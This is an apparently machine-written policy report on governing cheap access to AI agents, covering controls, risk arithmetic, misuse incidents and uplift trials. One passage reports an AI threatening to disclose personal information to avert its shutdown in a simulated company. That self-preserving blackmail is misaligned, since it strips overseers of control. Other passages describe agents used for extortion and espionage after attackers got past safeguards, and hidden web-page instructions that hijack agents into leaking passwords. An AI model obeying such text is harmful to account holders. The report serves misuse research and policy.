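# Governing cheap, universal access to highly capable AI agents

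## What cheap universal access means, and three ways to control it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a laboratory interface. Companies now sell agents to the general public for the price of an ordinary subscription. Governing access to agents means deciding who may use an agent, which of its abilities each user gets, and who monitors how it is used.

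On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agent Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. Dots had previously required a $100 plan, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The agent can browse the web, send emails and make purchases within the accounts a user connects to it. Suppose three people subscribe that week. A security engineer wants help finding weaknesses in her employer's software. An amateur biologist working in his garage wants the agent to read papers, plan an experiment and price the supplies. An extortionist wants to find organisations that hold sensitive records and would pay to keep them private. All three pay $20 for the same agent, and the engineer's first requests may look much like the extortionist's.

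Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the extortionist, a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude Code helped to break into networks, chose which data to take and used the victims' financial records to set the ransom. Anthropic judged that such a campaign would otherwise have required a team. Because this is one company's account of its own product, it is good evidence that such attacks can happen but a poor guide to how common they are.

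### Why an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent carries out steps itself, whereas a chatbot describes them for the user to carry out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, "with little to no human oversight", plan, adapt over multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. It identifies the capacity to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI.

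For misuse, an agent differs from a chatbot in how much it leaves the user to do. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions must still understand them, apply them and notice when something has gone wrong, and an unskilled person can get stuck at any of those points. An agent does some of that work, but not all of it. An agent with a browser can order the amateur biologist's supplies, but he still has to do the bench work unless the agent can also use an automated laboratory.

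Acting over many steps also weakens a common kind of safeguard. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that content filters and trained refusals work best when misuse is a single harmful request. They expect these measures to be much less effective when harm builds up over a long sequence of actions that are each ordinary on their own. When an agent runs on the provider's computers, though, its actions can leave a record there, which is usually more informative than a record of what the customer asked.

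### Four things that "access" can mean

People who argue about wider access to agents may have different changes in mind, because the phrase can refer to at least four things. Price is what the customer pays. Availability is who may sign up, and where. Ability is what the agent can do once it has a task. Restriction is how much of that ability the provider blocks. Each can change without the others changing.

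The Dots release provides examples of the first two. For customers in the United States, the main change was that the cheapest plan including the agent went from $100 a month to $20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also extended Dots across plans to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where OpenAI had not previously offered it. A customer in Paris who was already paying for the $100 plan became eligible, at the same price, for an agent that Americans on that plan already had.

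An agent's capability can change without a change in its price. OpenAI routes Dots tasks among several underlying models. If it puts a better model behind the product, every subscriber has a more capable agent the same day for the same fee. The routing also helps explain the lower price, since by OpenAI's own measure GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

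OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes one form of restriction, automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early 2026. OpenAI warned that while it adjusted these measures, they might affect developers doing legitimate security work. Each adjustment changes what people can get out of the model, even though the model, the price and the sign-up rules stay the same.

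The distinction matters because the four quantities affect users differently. Saving $80 a month may well decide whether the amateur biologist subscribes. It can hardly matter to someone who demands half a million dollars from each victim, though greater ability or a looser restriction might matter to that person a great deal. Fully universal access would mean a price that deters nobody, sign-up open to all, and every ability available with nothing blocked. The large commercial services are some way from that, while a strong model that anyone can download comes closer.

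### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its provider or a cloud company, and customers reach it through an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on suitable hardware.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. The model processes inputs and produces outputs. The system is the finished product built around it, with an interface, web access and often a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Because the filter is separate from the model, a person who downloads only the parameters gets the model's abilities without the filter. Developers can train some refusals into the parameters, but Casper and colleagues consider the safeguards on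 open-weight models relatively easy to remove. The developer also has no account to suspend or log to read once the model is running on somebody else's machine.

The two categories overlap. Cloud companies also host open-weight models for paying customers, and they can check those customers' accounts. But they lack leverage, because a customer who dislikes the checks can download the same model and leave.

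### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases in which the system acts against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate malicious use from malfunctions, and put the effects of widespread deployment, such as disruption to labour markets, in a third category.

Gardhouse and colleagues give examples of agents going wrong when the customer meant no harm. When Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This was an accident, or at least incompetence. In a simulated company, Claude read in internal emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Researchers call this misalignment because nobody had asked for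 blackmail. Checking the customer would not have prevented either case.

Hijacking is harder to classify. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page to make someone else's agent hand over its owner's passwords when it reads the page. Gardhouse and colleagues count this as misuse, which is reasonable because a person intends the harm. But the account holder is the victim, so an identity check at sign-up would have examined the wrong person. Controls on customers mainly address customers who intend harm themselves.

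Even there, the content of a request often fails to settle the matter, because much of what agents do is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or ability serves both lawful and harmful ends. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone repairing software or someone planning to break into it. The company concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hampered good-faith work for this reason. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biological AI tools, calls restrictions based on content "fundamentally ill-suited to biology", arguing that nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. That may be too strong as a general rule, since some requests are plainly malicious and OpenAI still trains its models to refuse them. For the many requests that are ambiguous, a provider needs to know something about who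 is asking or what they do next.

### Three controls and where each one acts

To do harm with an agent, a customer has to open an account, obtain the abilities the task requires and put the agent to work. The three main controls act at different points in this process.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who a customer is, and often why they want the service. The checks apply to the person, usually at sign-up or when a customer asks for more than the ordinary service. The idea comes from banks, which use it to hinder money laundering.

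Capability gating gives users access to different models, or to different abilities of one model, according to risk and trust. The restriction applies to the ability, so a request for something outside the user's tier is blocked whoever the user is. The hard part is deciding where one ability stops and another starts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that developing biological AI models is largely machine-learning engineering. An agent that is good at general programming therefore already has some of the relevant skill, and a gate that covers only biology would not restrict it.

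Monitoring means observing use once a customer has access, to detect, stop and report misuse. It can begin with the first task, but it can only respond to what the customer has already done, so it may come late. Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but the criminal had already targeted the 17 organisations.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper about using access to AI to give cyber defenders an advantage, divides the technical means into nearly the same three categories: identity and authentication, controls on model capability, and monitoring. These categories overlap in practice. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads requests or outputs and blocks those in forbidden categories. It can enforce a gate, and its alerts can also be used for monitoring. Trusted-access programmes combine KYC with gating, because users must pass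 an identity check to get abilities that are blocked for everyone else.

One case shows how the three controls differ. Suppose the security engineer has proved her identity and her employer has confirmed that she tests its software, so the provider has placed her in a tier where the agent will search for serious vulnerabilities. For several months she works on her employer's systems. Then, over a few nights, her agent starts examining the network of a hospital with no connection to her employer and sorting through staff records.

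KYC doesn't flag her, because she is who she said she was. Gating doesn't stop her either, because her tier permits searching for vulnerabilities. Only monitoring can detect the change in her behaviour, and even then the reason is unclear. She may have taken on the hospital as a client, someone may have stolen her account, or she may have turned to crime. The provider can compare her conduct with the purpose she declared, as *Know Your Scientist* proposes for biologists. Because it has verified her identity, it can also question her and, if necessary, ban her without her simply opening another account. The terms of OpenAI's programme cover such a case by requiring people with trusted access to still follow the company's usage policies.

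### The position in December 2026

ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The subscriber count is the better guide to the reach of an agent like Dots, which comes with paid plans, though it includes subscribers who don't use the agent. Providers restrict some capabilities of their strongest hosted models, and OpenAI has offered its more permissive cyber models by invitation. Casper and colleagues wrote in July that open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Restricting a hosted model may therefore do more to delay access to a capability than to prevent it permanently.

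None of the three controls has a long record with AI agents, but biology has a longer one. Its techniques are dual use, some have become cheap enough for people outside universities and companies, and suppliers have had to decide whom to serve and what to ask. Three precedents from biology are relevant to agents. Amateur laboratories, often called do-it-yourself biology, opened bench work to people not affiliated with an institution.

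The second precedent is the screening of gene synthesis orders. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and can check that the buyer is genuine and has a lawful use for the DNA. Screening depends on a chokepoint, a step that a harmful project must pass through and that few enough suppliers control for checks to work. Whether the provider of a hosted model controls a similar chokepoint depends a good deal on how capable downloadable models are.

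The third precedent is the cloud laboratory, a highly automated facility that customers use remotely by specifying experiments in software. It is the closest match to a hosted agent because the customer sends instructions and the operator's equipment carries them out.

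## How wider and cheaper access changes the risk of misuse

The argument that wide access to AI agents raises the risk of misuse rests on five claims: more people can use an agent, a few of them want to cause harm, the agent supplies skill that those few lack, runs are cheap enough for them to try many times, and defences improve more slowly than agents do. If all five hold, the number of successful attacks rises even though almost every user is harmless.

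### The premises and their objections

There is little serious dispute that cheaper access brings in more users, but it is less clear who they are. The price hardly matters to a professional extortionist, so a cut mostly attracts people who plan no crime, and the number of malicious users grows more slowly than the total. It could still grow substantially, because some people who want to do harm don't expect to make money from it and, like a teenager with a grudge, may not be able to afford $100 a month.

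Intent to cause serious harm is rare, and people who have it seldom persist. Published reports of AI-assisted attacks are few relative to the number of users. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database, lists 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, though it can include only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. There appear to be no good measurements of intent, or of how many people continue after a first failure. But if even one in a million of a billion users intended serious harm, that would be 1,000 people. Agents may also reduce the persistence that a crime requires, because someone who would have given up after an evening with a manual can leave an agent working overnight.

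The claim that agents can supply skills a person lacks is strongest for crimes committed entirely on computers, such as breaking into a network and copying files. Physical steps, such as an amateur biologist's lab work, still take practice that an agent cannot fully replace.

The hardware for cheap repetition will exist. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. It is unclear whether anyone will want that many, and nearly all would do lawful work, but attackers benefit from volume. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research released around a security conference in August 2026 suggested AI was making familiar attacks faster and more numerous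 without replacing them with new kinds. However, a thousand attempts may all fail for the same reason, and each one gives the provider or the victim another chance to notice.

Defenders can buy the same agents as attackers. A hospital can have an agent look for weaknesses in its network before an extortionist's agent does. More evidence supports this objection than any other, but the evidence on it is also the most mixed.

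### A simple model

Multiplying the steps together gives a rough idea of how many attacks succeed in a year:

expected successes = users × share with harmful intent × chance of trying × chance of success

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 intends harm, 1 in 10 of those people makes an attempt in a given year, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds.

| Invented example | 1 million users | 1 billion users |
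|---|---|---|
| People who intend harm (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 100,000 |
| People who try (1 in 10 of those) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected successes (1 in 100 attempts) | 0.1 | 100 |

With a million users, there is about one successful misuse every ten years, and with a billion there are about two a week, even though the agent is the same and the users are no worse on average. A regulator watching the smaller service could go for years without seeing an incident and reasonably conclude that the risk was negligible.

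Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the result tenfold. If the provider installs a better model and the chance of success rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the same billion users produce 1,000 successes instead of 100. Cutting any one factor to a tenth would reduce the 100 successes to 10, but each of the four factors would need a very different kind of control.

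| Factor cut to a tenth | What has to happen among a billion users | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 million people lose access | Price and sign-up rules |
| Share with harmful intent | 90,000 of the 100,000 people who intend harm stay out, while honest users stay in | KYC |
| Chance of trying | 9,000 of the 10,000 people who would have tried hold back | KYC and monitoring, through deterrence |
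| Chance of success | 90 of the 100 attacks that would have succeeded fail | Capability gating, and monitoring that stops an attack in time |

Reducing the number of users is the crudest method. In this example, it takes the agent away from 10 million people for each attack it prevents. KYC is more selective, but it has to find 90,000 people in a billion. If it also rejected 1% of honest users by mistake, it would turn away about 10 million people. KYC may be more useful for making people less likely to try, since a person whose real name is on the account has more reason to hesitate. Gating doesn't require the provider to know users' intentions, so it also blocks the security engineer from the previous section unless the provider has some way to let her through.

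Average success rates can hide large differences in skill. If 100 of the 10,000 people in the example are experts who succeed half the time, and the other 9,900 are novices who never succeed, there are 50 successes. If an agent then raises the novices' chance to 1 in 100 and does nothing for the experts, the novices add 99 successes, for a total of 149. A control that stopped every novice but no experts would prevent those 99 and leave the original 50. This is a fairly realistic worry, because experts are the people most likely to get around a control.

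The formula also counts successes without measuring the harm each one causes. A hundred successes might be a hundred emptied bank accounts or a hundred hospitals without working computers. The cyberattack model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes harm as one of four slightly different factors: the number of people or groups who attempt an attack, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that the necessary steps succeed, and the harm from a success. It divides uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with AI than with their existing means, into three kinds. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. The simple formula leaves out target uplift, which may matter most to a criminal who already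 succeeds against small firms.

To put numbers on these factors, the modellers start from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much AI changes each factor. The method paper behind the work, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), combines the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible risks. The spread shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out, but it still rests on expert judgement about things that few people have been able to count.

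### What a lower price buys

Lower prices let more people use an agent and let each person make more attempts at misuse. These repeated attempts are easy to overlook because they require no new users.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 0.1% of the time. A person with $10,000 can pay for 100 attempts. The probability that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. Now suppose the price falls to a thirteenth, about $7.70, while the agent's capability and the person's budget stay the same. The person can then pay for about 1,300 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.999¹³⁰⁰, or about 73%.

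The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls roughly thirteenfold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. They measured the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The rate varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. It also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This is a problem for defenders, because the abilities getting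 cheaper fastest are the ones they have had the least time to prepare for.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real costs. Carrying out an attack involves practical work, unlike answering a multiple-choice question. An agent doing that work makes mistakes, tries again and sometimes waits for a person, so the cost of a finished task may well fall more slowly than the cost of an answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which includes software engineering among its tests, gives a lower estimate, with the cost of a given level of ability falling 5- to 10-fold a year. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

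Much of the cost of an attempt may have nothing to do with AI. If half of the $100 goes on supplies whose price stays the same, a thirteenfold fall in the cost of the AI lowers the total only to about $54. Then $10,000 buys 185 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is about 17% rather than 73%.

The calculation also requires attempts to be independent, meaning that one failure has no bearing on whether the next attempt fails, and often they are not. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the agent cannot do the task at all, and a 1% chance that it can, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success is about 1% whether the agent makes 100 attempts or 1,300. After several dozen failures, the task is almost certainly beyond the agent, and spending more on further attempts won't help. Repeated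 attacks on one well-defended target probably follow this pattern. Attacks on thousands of small firms, each with its own weaknesses, are closer to independent.

If the attacker or the agent learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the simple calculation understates the danger. On a hosted model, however, the provider can cut the attempts short. Suppose it has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt and permanently bans the person when it does. A ban is then ten times as likely as a success on each attempt, and the chance of ever succeeding never exceeds about 9%, however much the person spends. This limit holds only if the ban lasts, which usually requires an identity check, and it does not apply to a downloaded model.

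### Wider access and better performance

Falling costs give more people access to existing AI abilities and also make new ones possible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish these two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms become more efficient, a given level of performance requires less investment in computing power (the access effect), and the same investment buys higher performance (the performance effect).

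Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes how falling costs like these spread new abilities. A large investor is the first to train a model with a new ability. As training becomes more efficient, smaller companies can afford to train one too, and eventually individuals can. By then the large investor has trained something better, so it keeps its lead even though the original ability has spread. If that ability is dangerous, a few organisations have it first and many people have it later.

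Training costs alone understate how fast abilities spread, because people also use models that others have trained. Pilz and colleagues account for this later in their paper, where they discuss hosted services and the release of model parameters. The distinction between access and performance effects also applies to customers. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, the access effect is that an agent that used to cost more is now affordable, and the performance effect is that next year's $20 buys a better one. Both effects have been strong. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. On the access side, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data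 insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

The performance effect is easier for governments to handle than the access effect. It creates new dangers, but at first these are confined to a handful of companies, which a government can question. The access effect gives existing abilities to people nobody has checked, often through suppliers that don't want to check them. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of large investors to address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

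They also expect the leaders' better models to help protect everyone else, but this works less well for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once a cheap model does a task about as well as anyone needs, a better one adds little. For example, if a cheap agent can already write a fraudulent email that its target believes, the leading company's model can't protect the target by writing better.

### Marginal risk

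Some of the harm people do with agents would have happened without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology or other models. In the billion-user example, suppose the same 10,000 people would have succeeded one time in 200 with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. Then 50 of the 100 successes would have happened without agents, and the marginal risk is the other 50.

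The test proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, but noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

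They also worked through two cases, with opposite results. Finding software vulnerabilities automatically posed a low marginal risk in early 2024, because attackers already had tools for it, defenders could use the same tools, and no criminal was known to have succeeded at it with an open model. Sexual images altered to show real people posed a considerable marginal risk, because open models had made them much easier for non-experts to produce, the software ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

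The 2024 conclusion about vulnerabilities depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since, so that conclusion is no longer a reliable guide. The test itself is still useful because anyone can repeat it with current evidence.

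A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. An agent that can break into networks adds a great deal of risk compared with a web search, but much less compared with a downloadable model that is nearly as good, even if 100 million more people get the agent. A company deciding whether to release a product may reasonably prefer the second comparison. But if every company does so, each can truthfully report that its own release adds little risk, even though the releases together raise the risk far above where it started. Marginal risk alone, whether low or high, also doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the benefits, which in the invented example would include whatever 900 million people lose when they are shut out.

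### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance refers to whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect against all of them. But defenders have better access to their own systems and can search the records for signs of an intruder. If both sides get the same agent, these advantages may cancel out or one may outweigh the other, and the formula does not determine which.

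The most hopeful possibility is that defenders get the best agents first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one attempt to arrange this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, to search their own software. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. According to Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026), notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that month, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

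Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Security leaders had already told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. The premise that defences lag therefore looks about half right. Agents help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses faster, but repairs also depend on people, testing and organisations that are slow to update. Project Glasswing gave defenders only a short head start, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

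Evidence on actual harm is still inconclusive. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to The Express Tribune's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026). Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, however, found no detectable increase between polls in June and September. Businesses may have been affected more than individuals.

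The balance also differs by field. Pilz and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's review of military technologies, which found that the effect of greater investment by both sides varied widely and that missiles probably favoured the attacker. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology does too. They note that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while a new drug or vaccine takes far longer to develop and reach people. If the defender's agent cannot make up for that delay, giving both sides the same agent favours the attacker, and the case for controlling access is stronger in biology than in software.

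## What misuse and uplift studies show so far

Evidence about the misuse of AI agents comes from incidents, controlled trials with people, and tests of agents working alone. An incident shows what somebody did with AI, but seldom whether they could have done it without AI. A controlled trial measures uplift directly by giving similar people different tools and comparing their results. However, it uses a safe substitute for the crime and covers only the models available at the time. Researchers can quickly repeat a test of an agent working alone when a new model appears, but such a test leaves out the user and often the victim's defences.

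Trials and agent tests help to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but only incidents provide evidence of how many people want to do harm and how many of them try.

### Three documented campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, apparently within about a month. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, extracted passwords, and helped with the break-ins and ransom demands. The criminal decided on the crime, wrote a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets, and got past the product's safeguards. Anthropic's threat-intelligence team discovered the operation on the company's own service. Anthropic banned the accounts and then began building a classifier for this type of activity.

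Anthropic concludes that an attack's complexity no longer indicates the attacker's skill, because AI can supply expertise instantly. This case only partly supports that conclusion. The agent's clearest contribution was labour, and the instruction file contained detailed attack methods, which suggests that the criminal already knew a good deal about breaking into networks.

The second campaign took place in mid-September 2025, and Anthropic disclosed it in November. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* reports that people picked the targets and got past the safeguards, and the agent then did much of the rest, from surveying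 networks to copying data out. The group got into only a small number of its targets. Anthropic detected unusual patterns of use through its internal monitoring, disabled the accounts and notified the authorities.

Check Point Research (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed this account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking machines, that let others look for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much of the work the agent did.

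In the best-documented case of 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and stole hundreds of millions of citizen records. The operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that researchers at Gambit Security discovered the attack when they found the operator's conversations with Claude accessible online.

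Researchers recovered 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands, spanning 34 sessions, from the attacker's servers. With about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, the agent did most of the typing, but a person kept directing it. About three-quarters of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems came from AI-assisted work. The attacker also used a custom tool to go through more than 300 compromised servers and produce nearly 2,600 reports on them, a job that would normally take a team of analysts.

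GPT-4.1 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, since GPT-5 had come out the previous August. Restricting only the newest models would not have affected that part of the operation.

### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of novices, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

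Participants worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no advice from staff. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

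| Share completing the core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The work proved much harder than expected, with or without AI. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

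The group with models did better on most of the other measures. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also finished cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the data are consistent with either.

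The participants' records help explain why the benefit was not larger. On the task that required analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong sequences and named the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to spot such errors. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

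The trial tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. All of these models are now well behind the frontier. Participants used them as advisers and did the bench work themselves, in a laboratory and with materials supplied by the researchers. The results are therefore weak evidence about a current agent that can order supplies or run equipment. They are still the best available evidence on someone like the amateur biologist in his garage, although he would have had to supply his own laboratory and materials.

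Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. This suggests that an agent that needs less from its user could provide more uplift than a chatbot built on the same model.

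In a later trial, published in July 2026 as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased frontier model, another used an ordinary search engine, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

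Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement in new or revised plans as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. The biological plans showed no material improvement. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and they no longer did when the test was repeated after the developer changed the model's training and filters.

The standard is strict, so a small but real benefit could fail to meet it. The grades are also experts' guesses about what would have worked, because nobody carried out the plans. The trial does show why good answers are an unreliable sign of uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology cases, yet the plans written with the model were not materially better overall than those written with a search engine.

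Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from a review of this literature that AI mainly improves performance on digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier. The main dispute is over tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. According to one analysis they cite, the laboratory trial understates the risk because tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than biologists tend to assume. The trial's results give this view some support, since novices in both groups did much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, even though people traditionally learn it from a mentor. A trial with current agents would be a better way to settle the question than more argument about 2025 models.

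### Agents tested alone

Biologists increasingly use specialised software to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones. Much of it is hard for outsiders to operate, but if agents can operate it on request, that difficulty no longer protects against misuse. Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested seven agents on the first stages of such work in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026).

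Lee and colleagues first asked seven agents to name a suitable tool for a task, using 61 questions in two formats and running each three times. Many agents scored about 80% when a question described a single function, such as generating a protein structure. All seven did worse when the question described a goal within a realistic project. The researchers then had the agents operate two tools, one that predicts the effects of mutations in viruses and one that designs proteins. The agents could run both, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes that nobody was there to correct.

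Adding biological detail to the request did not reliably improve the results, so an expert would not necessarily have got more out of the agents than a novice. Closed models, whose parameters are not public, often refused the riskier tasks or had their answers blocked by filters, so their scores on those tasks reflect their safeguards as well as their ability. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function. They describe what they measured as initial interactions with the tools, far short of a weapon.

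Tests in computer security come much closer to the real activity. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a way in.

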